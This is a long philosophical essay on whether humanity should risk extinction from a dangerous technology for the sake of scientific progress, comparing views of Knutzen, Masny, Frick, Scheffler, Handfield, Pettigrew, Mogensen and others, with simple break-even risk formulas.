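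Fanciullo uses his series of futures against philosophers who value humanity's existence or its debts to the past, but it can also test the value of progress. Someone who gives scientific progress any independent weight may have to say that completing science could make up for slightly negative total welfare. That sounds less strange than saying the same of bare survival, because explorers and scientists accept hardship for the sake of discovery, though they choose it, unlike the people in Fanciullo's futures.

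Progress-value is also limited. Total welfare could in principle rise without limit, but once people understood nature completely, science could add no more progress-value. Knutzen accepts that if humanity had never taken up any telic project, or had completed all the valuable ones, extinction would not be bad in this respect. He recognises that many people will find this very implausible. He answers that extinction could still be bad in those cases for other reasons, since he is explaining only part of its badness. People may also take up new projects before they finish the old ones.

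### If collective meaning works like individual meaning

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Michal Masny (2025) grants for the sake of argument that a history can be collectively meaningful, and asks what follows if such meaning works like meaning in a single life. On Wolf's account, people find meaning through projects that are objectively valuable, that they care about, and that they take part in rather than admire from a distance. Masny applies this account to humanity as a whole and finds that the reasons to avoid extinction are much less fragile than they are in *Unfinished Business*.

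Wolf does not require a project to have an end point. Her examples of people with meaningful lives are Mother Teresa, Einstein and Cézanne, only one of whom was a scientist. If humanity's projects are like theirs, then making art and treating people decently should also give history meaning, and nobody can ever complete either. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun more than 140 years ago, but artists will still have more to make. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but some people still practise it, and even keeping the present laws in force takes constant effort. Masny concludes that these projects will never stop giving us reasons to continue the human story.

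Masny is persuasive about art. Knutzen never denies that it would be good for people to go on making it, and leaves it out only because he is interested in progress towards a goal. Decent treatment is a harder case. A doctor's life may be full of meaning, but that is no reason to want more sick people. Similarly, the fight against injustice does not seem to be a reason for there to be people who suffer it. Masny does not directly answer this argument. He could say that living together on decent terms is an achievement in itself, even when nobody needs rescuing, and that it requires people. A just society would then be a reason for humanity to continue.

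The two also disagree about whether a project can give people a reason to survive before they have begun it. Masny imagines a humanity that never took up science, art or moral reform and lives in what Wolf calls "hazy passivity". A person who lived like that would have a reason to find something worth doing. This humanity likewise has a reason to begin such projects, and therefore to survive long enough to pursue them. On Knutzen's account, its extinction would involve no loss of this kind, because it has not begun any of these projects. Masny's view is more convincing, as the example of the climber helps to show. If reaching the top is valuable whether or not anyone has set out, it can give someone still at the bottom a reason to climb.

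Knutzen's remaining criticism is that a utilitarian who adds up welfare has no basic preference for a long history over a crowded one. That utilitarian would choose one enormous generation over a trillion smaller ones if it had more total welfare. Knutzen presents his own view as essentially historical. Masny replies with two futures in which billions of people complete science with the same amount of work and cooperation. The first takes 50 years, and the second takes 5,000 because fewer people are working at any given time. He thinks these futures are plausibly equal in collective meaning, and that we expect longer histories to be more meaningful only because science in fact takes a long time.

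Someone who still prefers a series of small steps to a single giant leap is valuing how evenly the achievement is spread, and Masny points out that a utilitarian could value an even spread of happy lives too. This reply seems right about length, but it doesn't address the idea of building on earlier work, since even 50 years is long enough for one discovery to lead to another.

Masny's conclusions all depend on individual and collective meaning being alike. If they are not, his criticisms lose their basis, but collective meaning then needs its own account, including an explanation of why it differs so much from individual meaning. Knutzen does not seem to have published a reply. In the original paper, he leaves open whether it makes sense to apply the concept to whole societies at all.

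### Gambling to finish

Neither philosopher discusses whether to develop a technology that might kill everyone, so we can only infer what their views imply for that choice. Suppose first that only completing science matters, and that giving up the technology would make that impossible. Stagnation is then no better than extinction, even if it lasts a billion years, so the break-even risk is 100 per cent, as it was for the person who valued only further progress.

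Someone who cared only about finishing science would risk everyone's life even if only one question remained, and would have no objection to extinction once it was answered. This is good evidence that finishing cannot be all that matters, and Knutzen does not claim that it is. He also gives weight to welfare, so he can object to a reckless gamble even when stopping would leave science unfinished forever.

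Who takes the risk also matters. An anonymous reviewer asked Knutzen whose business is unfinished, since for much of history only privileged groups in a few cultures did science, sometimes in ways that harmed others. Knutzen answers that extinction can be bad because it cuts off a project, even if not everyone shares that project. That may be true, but it does not follow that people who care about completing science may risk the lives of those who don't.

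Although someone who cares only about finishing would never agree to stop for good, they could agree to a very long pause. If completing science in 5,000 years is as good as completing it in 50, delay costs nothing as long as people get there eventually. Bostrom's utilitarian, by contrast, counts every second of delay as a loss that greater safety has to outweigh. Let p be the risk of extinction from developing the technology now, r the lower risk after a pause, and q the chance that humanity dies out during the pause or never resumes work. Assume also that people who survive the technology will complete science. Waiting is then better when:

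> (1 − q) × (1 − r) > 1 − p

A pause that would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent is worthwhile as long as q is below about 11 per cent. The length of the pause does not appear in the formula and matters only because a longer pause gives people more time to die out or lose interest.

Stopping for good looks much better if ongoing projects count too. Let w be the share of a successful future's collective meaning that comes from new scientific progress, and suppose the rest comes from things a stagnant humanity could do just as well and for just as long, such as making art. Stagnation then keeps 1 − w of the value, and the break-even risk falls from 100 per cent to w. If a fifth of the meaning comes from new science, people should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. That is still an enormous risk, but the calculation counts only collective meaning, and nobody knows how to measure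 w.

The break-even risk could be lower still. Wolf thinks people should want enough meaning in their lives, and perhaps should not try to get as much as possible. Masny says in a note that the same might be true of collective meaning, though he leaves open when, if ever, a history would have enough. If art and a decent society were enough, further discoveries would add no meaning that mattered, and a stagnant humanity would have no reason to risk extinction for them.

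### Halting a technology and halting progress

So far we have assumed that if people give up the technology, science stops as well. Whether it does depends on how much they give up. A ban on one dangerous invention is very different from a ban on all new technology, and neither is the same as an end to progress. Progress could even end without a ban, as in the stagnation case in *Unfinished Business*, where physical limits stop it.

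A ban on all new technology would badly damage science. Physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider to find the Higgs boson, and without new instruments they would eventually run out of new things to observe. Mathematicians would suffer less, and astronomers might spend decades on the data they already had. Enforcement could do further harm if officials had to supervise research to make sure nobody developed new technology.

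If people gave up only a method for making dangerous viruses, most of this damage would not occur. The searches for a unified theory of physics and for life on other planets could go on much as before. Biologists would lose only one part of their subject, because understanding a dangerous virus may require some of the same knowledge as making one. Other scientists might lose almost nothing.

Let f be the share of the remaining scientific progress that people could still make without the technology. Stagnation, which is now a poor name for it, keeps that share as well as all the ongoing projects, so the break-even risk becomes:

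> p* = w × (1 − f)

If half of all collective meaning comes from new science and 80 per cent of that science is still possible, the break-even risk is 10 per cent. If new science were the only thing that mattered, it would be 20 per cent. Both figures assume that partial progress is valuable in proportion to its size, which fits Knutzen's view that getting closer to the goal is worth something. For someone who thinks only completion has value, achieving 80 per cent is worth nothing, and the break-even risk returns to 100 per cent.

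A technology that would help with nearly every kind of research is harder to give up. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on never developing AI argued that AI could speed up work that might otherwise take millennia. However, someone who cares only that humanity eventually completes science would lose nothing from slow progress unless people could never finish without help. Knutzen allows that minds like ours may be unable to grasp some parts of nature, in which case the only way to complete science might be to build better minds or improve our own. But no one knows where the limits of human understanding lie, so a person who accepted the gamble would be risking extinction on a guess that humans could not finish alone.

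Art could lose something too. In a passage Knutzen quotes, Ord imagines descendants who have enhanced their memory and imagination and can create entirely new forms of art. Without the technology for such enhancement, those forms might never exist. Still, artists have made a great deal with unenhanced minds, and nothing suggests they are about to run out of ideas.

Justice seems to depend least on new inventions. Masny gives the abolition of slavery and the adoption of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as examples of moral projects, and people achieved both largely by changing laws and norms. Technology can help, for example by making it cheaper to feed everyone, but people can treat one another better without waiting for any particular invention. A society that gave up a dangerous technology could therefore become far more just than any so far. If Masny is right, this would be a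 reason to want that society to exist, but if Knutzen is right, it would matter only on the assumption that humanity continues, and would give no extra reason to prefer stopping to a gamble that might end in extinction.

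## Surviving without advancing: the value of survival

Suppose humanity gives up the dangerous technology and lives on for a million years at roughly its present level. People still marry, argue, make music and teach their children. Knutzen would find this history disappointing, and a utilitarian would regret that a far larger population never came to exist. But some philosophers think humanity's continued existence would preserve the most important thing about the future.

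### Frick's argument against counting extra lives

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. He calls the first the Argument from Additional Lives. The longer humanity lasts, the more happy people will live. Each happy life makes the world better, all else equal, and people have a moral reason to make the world better, so they have a moral reason to keep humanity going. (The words "all else equal" set aside side effects, such as the suffering a longer human history might cause to animals.)

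Frick accepts the intuition of neutrality and denies that each extra happy life makes the world better. He thinks wellbeing is valuable only if someone exists to have it. If a child is going to be born, it matters that the child's life goes well, but the happiness the child would have is no reason to have the child.

On Frick's view, it still matters which of two possible children a couple has if one would have a much better life, because the value of wellbeing depends on someone's existing, whoever it is. He compares two outcomes in which the same first person has a wellbeing of 5. The second person is at 3 in one outcome, and a different second person is at 5 in the other. The outcome with two people at 5 is better, although no one in it is better off than they would have been in the other.

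Frick also has to answer Broome, who argued that neutrality would let the arrival of a happy person, Ann, offset a real loss to Bob. Frick says that a world with Ann and a world without her are on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Broome's objection relies on a further principle, that whatever is worse for the people who exist anyway is worse overall, and Frick thinks the most plausible version of neutrality does not include it. This makes his view consistent, but it doesn't make the verdict about Bob easier to accept.

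Like Knutzen, Frick objects that adding up happy lives gives no basic reason to prefer a long history to a crowded one. He wants a reason for humanity to last that is not also a reason for it to have more people at any one time.

### Protecting something valuable

Frick proposes that humanity has final value, and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. He points to humanity's capacities for complex language, rational thought and moral concern, and to its art, science and sense of history. People can cherish or protect something valuable without wanting there to be more of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people may want to preserve without wanting a second one.

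Not everything valuable needs to be protected. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, Frick credits Korsgaard with the observation that a concert is meant to end, so people can value it fully without wishing it would go on. A language or species can last a very long time if people take care of it, and Frick thinks that caring about its survival is part of valuing it properly.

Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If Frick means that individual humans have final value, people could respect everyone alive, create nobody new, and let humanity end. If he means that humanity as a whole has final value, then it is more like a forest, and valuing a forest requires planting new trees in it but not planting another forest. Frick can accept this comparison. On his view, people have a reason to have enough children to keep humanity going, but that reason does not extend to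 having more. He would still have to say how many people are enough, and Finneron-Burns doubts there is a clear answer.

The idea of protecting a valuable thing instead of increasing the amount of value draws on a non-political conservatism, the bias towards existing value that Cohen (2011) defends in *Rescuing conservatism*. Suppose a museum owns a vase worth 5 units of value, and it can either add a second vase worth 5 or destroy the first to make room for one worth 10. A utilitarian would be indifferent, because the total is 10 either way, but Cohen's conservative would keep the first vase.

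A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for this bias. A thing may matter to someone because of their relationship to it, as a family photograph does. It may matter as the particular valuable thing it is. And people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape. Each could be a reason to keep humanity, but the first applies only to those with the right relationship to it, which in practice means us. None makes the bias absolute, so a large enough gain could still justify replacing humanity.

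The bias has no settled justification. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three accounts and raises problems for two, including one based on people's attitudes.

### Attachment to future generations

Scheffler (2018) begins with people's attitudes. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. People already alive can live out their lives, but nobody will come after them. Scheffler thinks most of us would find this unbearably depressing, and that many things we now enjoy doing would lose their appeal.

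He concludes that we already have strong reasons to care about future generations, and sorts them into four kinds. Reasons of interest come from activities whose value depends on what happens after we die, such as research on cancer or making bridges safer in earthquakes. Reasons of love come from our affection for humanity itself. Reasons of valuation come from the other things we value, such as friendship, singing and good jokes, which would all disappear with humanity. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for part of the value of what we do.

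All four start from things people are already attached to. Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* that Scheffler does not think a thing's value is by itself a reason to create more of it. But when people value something that exists, they also want to preserve it. This conservative disposition is part of valuing anything, and it gives people a reason to care about the future.

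Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, objects that Scheffler's account mostly describes how people feel. Someone who asks why they should worry about future generations may then just ask why they should love humanity. She also argues that if reasons of interest are selfish, it would be grotesque to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler replies that we have an interest in future generations partly because they matter to us, but Greaves thinks reasons of interest then add nothing new. She suspects that the whole account rests on the familiar utilitarian claim that future people matter.

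Scheffler's reasons lead to different choices than utilitarianism does, even if Greaves is right about where those reasons come from. A utilitarian would trade the present human way of life for any other that contained more welfare, but someone moved by Scheffler's reasons would hesitate because they are attached to what would be lost.

Meijers and Wolters worry instead that Scheffler's reasons are too weak. People in rich countries may have personal reasons to want less global poverty, but those are trivial compared with the harm poverty does to the poor. They also suggest a way to strengthen Scheffler's reasons. If people alive today need future generations in order to live worthwhile lives, they may owe it to one another, as a matter of justice, to keep humanity going. Anyone who gambled with extinction would then wrong other living people by risking their life's work as well as their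 lives.

### How much stagnation these views can accept

None of these views requires each generation to know more than the last, so on each of them humanity would lose little in a million years without progress. The capacities that Frick values do not depend on new inventions. Cohen's conservative would still have what they wanted to keep. Scheffler wants one generation to follow another in conditions that let people flourish, and Meijers and Wolters suggest that this may imply indifference about how many people there are.

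Scheffler's view gives less support to a complete standstill, however. If society gave up medical research, a researcher who had spent her career looking for a cure for cancer would lose much of the point of her work, just as she would in James's novel. Scheffler also sees humans as a creative species with a history of experiment and change, so people attached to humanity are attached partly to its inventiveness. Most of this would survive a ban on one technology but not a halt to all progress.

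For survival without progress to keep its value, people must also know about their past. Frick imagines humans surviving as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of those before it. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone, even though the species survived. A society that stops advancing can avoid this if it keeps its libraries and teaches its children what is in them.

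### Whether a longer history is better

If humanity's existence is valuable, two million years of it might seem twice as good as one million. In *A good exit*, Handfield tests this idea by comparing two possible histories of the species. In one, a population the size of New York City's survives for a short time. In the other, a population the size of that of Swindon, a much smaller English town, survives far longer. The total number of people who ever live is the same in both, and each life in one history can be paired with an equally good life in the other.

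Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He finds it plausible that a long life is better for a person than a short one with the same achievements, as with Haydn's life compared to Mozart's. But a species has no normal lifespan. He quotes the philosopher James Lenman, who says that today will seem to have been humanity's childhood if it lasts for many millennia, and its old age if it disappears tomorrow.

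Handfield admits that it is hard to argue about what is valuable for its own sake without begging the question, and someone who prefers the longer history can simply disagree. He also recognises that his comparison does not undermine Cohen's conservatism, the view that people should protect existing valuable things, however long those things have lasted or will last. A conservative could therefore try to save humanity today, and again in a thousand years, without thinking that a longer history is better.

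People may also need only a certain amount of future. Scheffler's critics have asked whether our projects would be worthless unless humanity lasted forever. Handfield assumes that other people need to carry on our projects for a substantial but finite time after we die. If 10,000 years were enough, people alive today would gain nothing in this respect from the million years after that. But people living 9,000 years from now would want more time for their own projects, so there might never be a good time for humanity to end, even if each generation had enough future.

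How much risk is worth taking depends on the value of additional centuries of survival. If success would last ten times as long as stagnation, the break-even risk for someone who cares only about survival is 90 per cent when every century counts equally. If 10,000 years are enough and both futures provide them, the break-even risk is zero.

### Survival in misery

In a case that Finneron-Burns calls Hell on Earth, humanity survives but everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. If the existence of the species has value whatever people's lives are like, this future is good in at least one way.

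Frick does not accept that. He thinks our reason to keep humanity going is a reason to keep it flourishing, not merely to keep it in existence. Finneron-Burns finds it unclear whether he thinks universal misery would end humanity or only destroy its value. Either way, his view would give us no reason of this kind to prolong a miserable humanity. A miserable period could still be worth enduring if better times might follow. Handfield similarly argues that ten or twenty generations of hardship are not enough to make extinction better, because later generations may flourish.

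The stagnation considered here would probably meet Frick's condition. Many people suffer today, but people also make art, reason together and enjoy one another's company. But adding the condition makes the value of survival depend on how people's lives go. It also requires a line between flourishing and misery, and Fanciullo's series of slightly improving futures is designed to make any such line look arbitrary.

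### Reasons that belong to particular generations

Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to postpone extinction are partial, meaning they depend on people's ties to their own projects and successors. The universe will not stay habitable forever, so some generation has to be the last and will see its projects cut short. Lenman thinks it makes no very obvious difference, from an impersonal standpoint, when this happens.

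Yet any generation that faces extinction can benefit by putting it off. A later generation will suffer the loss instead, but those people would not otherwise have existed, so on a person-affecting view nobody is worse off because of the delay. To show where this leads, Handfield sets out a simple model:

> w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

Here w_i is the wellbeing of generation i, and n is the number of generations. Private goods, p_i, are those the generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods, s_i, come from later generations continuing its projects, so they depend on how many generations follow.

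For example, suppose the present generation has 10 units of private goods and would gain 4 units of shared goods if one more generation carried on its work. The next generation would be the last, so it would have no shared goods, and harsh conditions would bring its private goods to −8. Having children would raise the present generation's total from 10 to 14. But the children's lives would not be worth living, and from an impartial standpoint it might be better not to create them.

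Handfield thinks humanity is almost certain to face such a conflict if it lasts long enough. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years, and moving to another solar system would only delay the problem. He expects people to be reluctant to recognise when humanity should end, because they will want their own projects to continue. He also thinks Cohen's conservatism would not change this, because the conservative reason to preserve humanity stays about as strong while the reasons to end it grow stronger.

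This is a good objection to the claim that humanity should survive for as long as possible, but it has little bearing on a decision made now. The conflict arises only when every later generation will probably have a terrible life, and nobody deciding about a new technology today faces that prospect. Partial reasons are also strongest when extinction is close. If a technology killed everyone this century, the people now alive would be the last generation, and their projects would be cut short. Handfield accepts in a note that an impartial observer would care about those projects too, though perhaps less than the people pursuing them.

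Partiality can also favour the technology. A parent whose child is dying of a disease that the technology might cure has as personal a reason to take the risk as anyone has to avoid it. Handfield's account does not determine which reason is stronger.

### Whether successors would count as humanity

A transformative technology that works exactly as its makers hoped could also threaten survival, by replacing humans with something else. People might upload their minds to computers, or conscious machines might take over science and art. Even if this produced more of everything valuable, Cohen's conservative could regret the loss of what it replaced.

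Whether humanity would survive such a change depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. Under either definition, humanity could continue without any human bodies. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, goes further and argues that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should bring about human extinction to free resources for them.

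Finneron-Burns tests these definitions against several imagined futures. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single couple who can barely feed themselves. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. She thinks humanity would be over in both, even though members of the species remain, so she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Because she considers the bodies necessary too, she concludes that a world of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than human extinction. Her argument for including bodies draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from a cosmic point of view who does the thinking and composing, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

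This explains why many people would dislike being replaced, but it is a weak argument for keeping bodies exactly like ours. Finneron-Burns notes that if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with greater abilities, most scholars of existential risk would probably see nothing especially bad in it. Humanity would also keep evolving during a million years of stagnation, so stopping technology would not preserve the present species for that long. If people don't mind this slow change, they may care more that each generation develops from the one before than about its anatomy.

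Scheffler says something close to this. He cares about a chain of generations in which people have familiar causal links to those before and after them. He doesn't mean only biological descent, and he puts no weight on any particular family line. Bennett also wanted the human story to continue, but he specified that it should do so with animals descended from present humans.

Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, doubts that even the chain of generations is essential. If aliens kidnapped the residents of Calgary and raised their descendants with no knowledge of life on Earth, those descendants would be human, and we might still wish them well, but they would not carry on anything we had started. Suppose instead that in the infertile world of *The Children of Men*, a shipload of stranded aliens learned everything they could of human culture and began debating whether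 Hamlet was really mad. The last humans would still regret the end of their species, but Crocker thinks they would regret it less, because their culture would go on. If machines took the aliens' place, he believes the effect on that regret would depend almost entirely on whether the machines were conscious.

Crocker's examples suggest that culture matters a great deal, and Handfield agrees that cultural extinction should concern us more than biological extinction. But he thinks future achievements benefit us only if they have a real connection to us, so we would gain nothing if an unrelated species in a distant galaxy happened to achieve what we hoped our descendants would.

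Machines trained on human writing would have such a connection, but it might be thin. The philosopher Wallace argues that the humanity we love is a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. He worries that even genetic enhancement could damage those meanings, because human achievements in sport, art and science get much of their meaning from human limits. For example, a high-jump record would mean little to people who could leap over houses. On this view, people could lose part of what they value about humanity without anyone dying, and stagnation would protect them from that loss.

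### Refusing the gamble

Frick does not say how strong the reasons to preserve humanity are, or exactly what they are reasons to do. Scheffler and Cohen do not calculate an acceptable risk of extinction either. Any verdict on risky progress must therefore be inferred from their views.

The clearest case is a person who values only survival, thinks a long enough future is enough, and can stop safely. As in the first example, this person should refuse any added risk of extinction, even one in a billion. If success might replace humans, they may refuse a technology that cannot kill anyone. Let c be the probability that a successful transition replaces humans, and let s be how far the successors count as humanity, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. If stagnation is worth 1, then:

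> V(success) = 1 − c × (1 − s)

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of replacement and the successors count half (s = 0.5). Success is then worth 0.8, so stopping is better even when the risk of extinction is zero. Bostrom and Ord would set s at 1 for successors who met their definitions, so the possibility of replacement would make no difference. Finneron-Burns would set s at 0, which would make success worth 0.6.

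Taken this strictly, the view would forbid a cure for every disease if the cure carried a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, and few people would accept that. Cohen's conservatism need not have this consequence, because he allows that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to keep what we have. Frick's view need not have it either, since final value can be one consideration among several.

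A person who values only survival and refuses risky technology also assumes that stopping is safe. If a stagnant humanity had a 5 per cent chance of dying out early, that person should accept any technology that lowered the total risk below 5 per cent, as long as they did not expect it to replace us.

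## One gamble in which progress and survival both count

People who care about both progress and survival will probably not refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction or accept a 99.9 per cent one. To see what they might accept, return to the stylised choice and give survival a weight of w and further progress a weight of 1 − w. (In the formulas for collective meaning, w was the share that comes from new science. Here it is the weight on survival.) Success brings both and scores 1, stagnation brings only survival and scores w, and extinction scores 0. The break-even risk is then:

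> p* = 1 − w

Someone who gives survival a weight of 0.9 should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, and someone who weights survival and progress equally should accept up to 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and like the first table they assume that both futures last equally long and that giving up the technology ends all progress.

Small differences in the weight greatly change the acceptable risk. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and few people could tell by introspection which of the two weights is theirs.

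One way to find the weight a person puts on survival is to ask what risk of extinction she would accept for the sake of progress. If she says 10 per cent, her weight is 0.9. But that weight can't help her decide whether 10 per cent is too much, because it only restates her answer. Mogensen makes a related point about standard decision theory. On the usual understanding, the theory derives the strength of people's preferences from their choices among gambles, so it can't supply a strength that exists before those choices.

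She could instead compare futures that involve no risk. Suppose she is indifferent between a million years of stagnation and 900,000 years in which people also complete science. If every year of survival counts the same, completing science is worth 100,000 years to her. A million years with completed science is worth 1.1 times as much as a million without it, so her break-even risk is about 9 per cent. The comparison gives the weight some independent support, but only if she can make such a trade.

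### Values without a common scale

Many people would have no idea how many years of human survival a unified theory of physics is worth. Knowing more might not help, because progress and survival may be like the careers in law and music, where neither is better and slightly improving one does not make it better than the other. Fanciullo follows Parfit in calling this relation imprecise equality.

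Suppose arguments can narrow the weight on survival only to a range from 0.5 to 0.95. Developing the technology is then better on every weight in that range if the risk is below 5 per cent, and worse on every weight if the risk is above 50 per cent. Between those figures, neither option is better overall. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 19 would improve the gamble without making it better than stopping. A society facing a 20 per cent risk would have to decide on some other basis.

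The weight could also represent confidence. A person might be 90 per cent sure that only survival matters and 10 per cent sure that only progress does, and use these figures as weights. She still needs an exchange rate, because neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's. Mogensen describes a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues to rescale each theory so that its values have the same variance, a standard measure of spread. If she does this across success, stagnation and extinction, the values are 1, 1 and 0 on the survival theory and 1, 0 and 0 on the progress theory, which already have the same variance. Her weight on survival therefore stays at 0.9, so she should accept an extinction risk of up to 10 per cent.

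MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale only over the options a person has. The stylised choice has two options, developing and stopping, and Mogensen points out that with two options this method always treats both theories as having the same amount at stake. The person therefore follows whichever theory she finds more probable. This makes the method a poor way to decide whether to take a risk, because it ignores the risk's size. She would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk if she were 51 per cent confident in survival, and accept a 99.9 per cent risk if she were 51 per cent confident in progress.

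### When more adds little

Using a fixed weight also means assuming that extra survival or progress is worth the same however much people already have. Suppose stagnation lasts a million years and success lasts a billion. If every year of survival counts equally, stagnation provides only a thousandth of the survival that success does. With a weight of 0.9 on survival, stagnation's total score is 0.0009, and the break-even risk is 99.9 per cent.

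But survival may be satiable, meaning that after a certain point more of it adds little. One curve with this property is:

> Value of surviving T years = T / (T + 10,000)

The first 10,000 years are worth half the maximum value for a future of any length. A million years scores 0.99 and a billion years scores almost exactly 1. The weight on survival is still 0.9 and only the value of later centuries has changed, but stagnation now scores 0.89 and the break-even risk is 11 per cent.

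People who are unsure whether survival is satiable face a further problem. Setting progress aside, suppose that on one theory the first 10,000 years are worth 1 and later years add nothing, while on a second theory every 10,000 years are worth 1. Success is worth 1 on the first theory and 100,000 on the second, while stagnation is worth 1 on the first and 100 on the second. For someone who gives the second theory a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected value is about 1,001 for success and 2 for stagnation. She should accept a 99.8 per cent risk, even though she is almost certain that the extra time is worthless.

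Mogensen discusses a result by Greaves and Ord with the same structure. When populations are large enough, a theory based on total value will outweigh one based on average value, even if people have little confidence in the total theory. The result holds only if the exchange rate between the theories doesn't depend on population size. Rescaling theories over the available options violates this condition, but this is the same method that failed to account for the size of the risk.

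Progress might be satiable too, and more of it might even make things worse. Mogensen reports Hurka's argument that it is more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. An artist's career can seem less impressive if the late work is much worse than the best. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If human history is like this, a million years of repeating old achievements could lower its excellence, and stagnation would be worse than extinction in that respect. If that loss is as large as the gain from success, and survival has a weight of 0.9, stagnation scores 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the break-even risk doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

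This seems to me the least convincing way to value achievement. It implies that a child who paints badly makes human history slightly worse. But a later mediocre composer doesn't reduce the value of Bach's work.

### Risk aversion and the case for extinction

So far the person in the example has been risk neutral. If she is cautious and squares the probability of success, as in the earlier example, developing scores (1 − p)². With a weight of 0.9 on survival, this lowers the break-even risk from 10 per cent to about 5. Her caution favours stopping because extinction is the worst outcome in the example. Caution has a different effect in Pettigrew's model, where a long miserable future is worse than extinction.

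The model has four possible futures. Pettigrew measures their value in years of extremely happy life, and stresses that the probabilities are speculative. The last column applies a mildly cautious attitude, which raises the probability of doing at least a given amount of good to the power 1.5. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as being certain to see 35.

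| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | almost all the rest | almost all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | 1.5 in a billion |

The happy future is a thousand times as likely as the miserable one, but the cautious person gives the miserable one more weight. Pettigrew imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund makes the happy future slightly more likely, but it also raises the chance of the miserable one by a third as much, because efforts to secure a long, happy future may produce a long, miserable one instead. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity, which makes both futures less likely. A risk-neutral donor should support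 the Happy Future Fund. The cautious donor should support the Quiet End Foundation, and even giving nothing would be better than supporting the Happy Future Fund.

Pettigrew considers whether values other than pleasure could reverse this. Great art and science would make the happy future better, while their absence would not make the miserable one worse. But by his figures, the cautious donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund to the Quiet End Foundation only if art and science made the happy future about 600 times as good as its pleasure alone does. If humanity's existence were valuable in itself, that could help more, because it would also make the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew doubts that it is, because he thinks humans matter for what they can do, such as love one another and make art, and in the miserable future they never do these things. He is not satisfied with any of the replies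 he considers, though he hopes the argument fails.

Mogensen objects that extinction is a gamble too. If AI caused it, the machines might go on to do great good or great harm, and wild animals would probably outlive us whatever the cause. He also shows that uncertainty about welfare elsewhere in the universe can change the result. In his version of the model, which uses somewhat different figures, a cautious person prefers extinction once the exponent is above about 1.38. He then supposes a 60 per cent chance that there is no welfare beyond the Earth, a 20 per cent chance of 10^25 units of happiness, and a 20 per cent chance of as much misery. The total welfare of the universe is now uncertain whatever humans do, so extinction no longer offers a safe result, and even a person with an exponent of 21 prefers survival.

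Mogensen admits that these figures are very crude. The reply also works only for people whose caution applies to the total welfare of the universe. For someone who is cautious about humanity's welfare, the fact that distant aliens may be happy or miserable is no reason to worry less about a miserable human future.

If Pettigrew is right, his argument counts against stagnation as well as progress, since people could be miserable for a very long time under either. Anyone who prefers stagnation out of caution therefore needs a reason to think it makes lasting misery less likely.

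### How much weight an added value can have

Fanciullo doubts that survival should have any weight of its own. He criticizes Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, among others. Kaczmarek and Beard appeal to debts to the dead in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. All of these writers give survival some value beyond the welfare of future people, and Fanciullo asks how much this adds.

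In the series of futures described earlier, lives barely worth living replace lives barely not worth living, one at a time. In the future just before good and bad lives balance, total welfare is very slightly negative. If this future is no better than extinction, the added value cannot make up for even the smallest shortfall, and Fanciullo concludes that this value must be tiny. If this future is better than extinction, survival must stop being better at some larger shortfall, and he sees no principled way to say where.

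Suppose there are a million lives, each worth plus or minus one unit, and humanity's existence is worth 1,000 units. Survival and extinction are then equally good when 499,500 lives are good and 500,500 are bad. Fanciullo asks why humanity's existence is worth 1,000 units instead of 10 or 100,000. Imprecise equality doesn't remove the problem, because even if many of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, there must still be a first one that is definitely worse.

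A defender can reply that a value may have a definite weight even if nobody knows what that weight is. Fanciullo accepts this and says he has not shown that the views he criticises are false. He thinks the difficulty should make us suspicious of them, especially since a view that counts only welfare gives a clear answer in every case. But its answers are clear partly because he made all the lives in his cases barely good or barely bad, so we need only count them. A utilitarian deciding about real futures would have to say how many mild pleasures make up for a day of torture, and any exact number would look just as arbitrary.

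Fanciullo is also too quick to conclude that the added value must be tiny if it cannot outweigh negative welfare. Survival might have great value if people's lives are good overall, and none otherwise. Such a value would almost never decide whether a future is better than extinction, since futures with good lives overall are already better. But the stylised choice also depends on how much better they are. A weight of 0.9 on survival limits the acceptable risk to 10 per cent, even if survival would be worthless in a miserable world.

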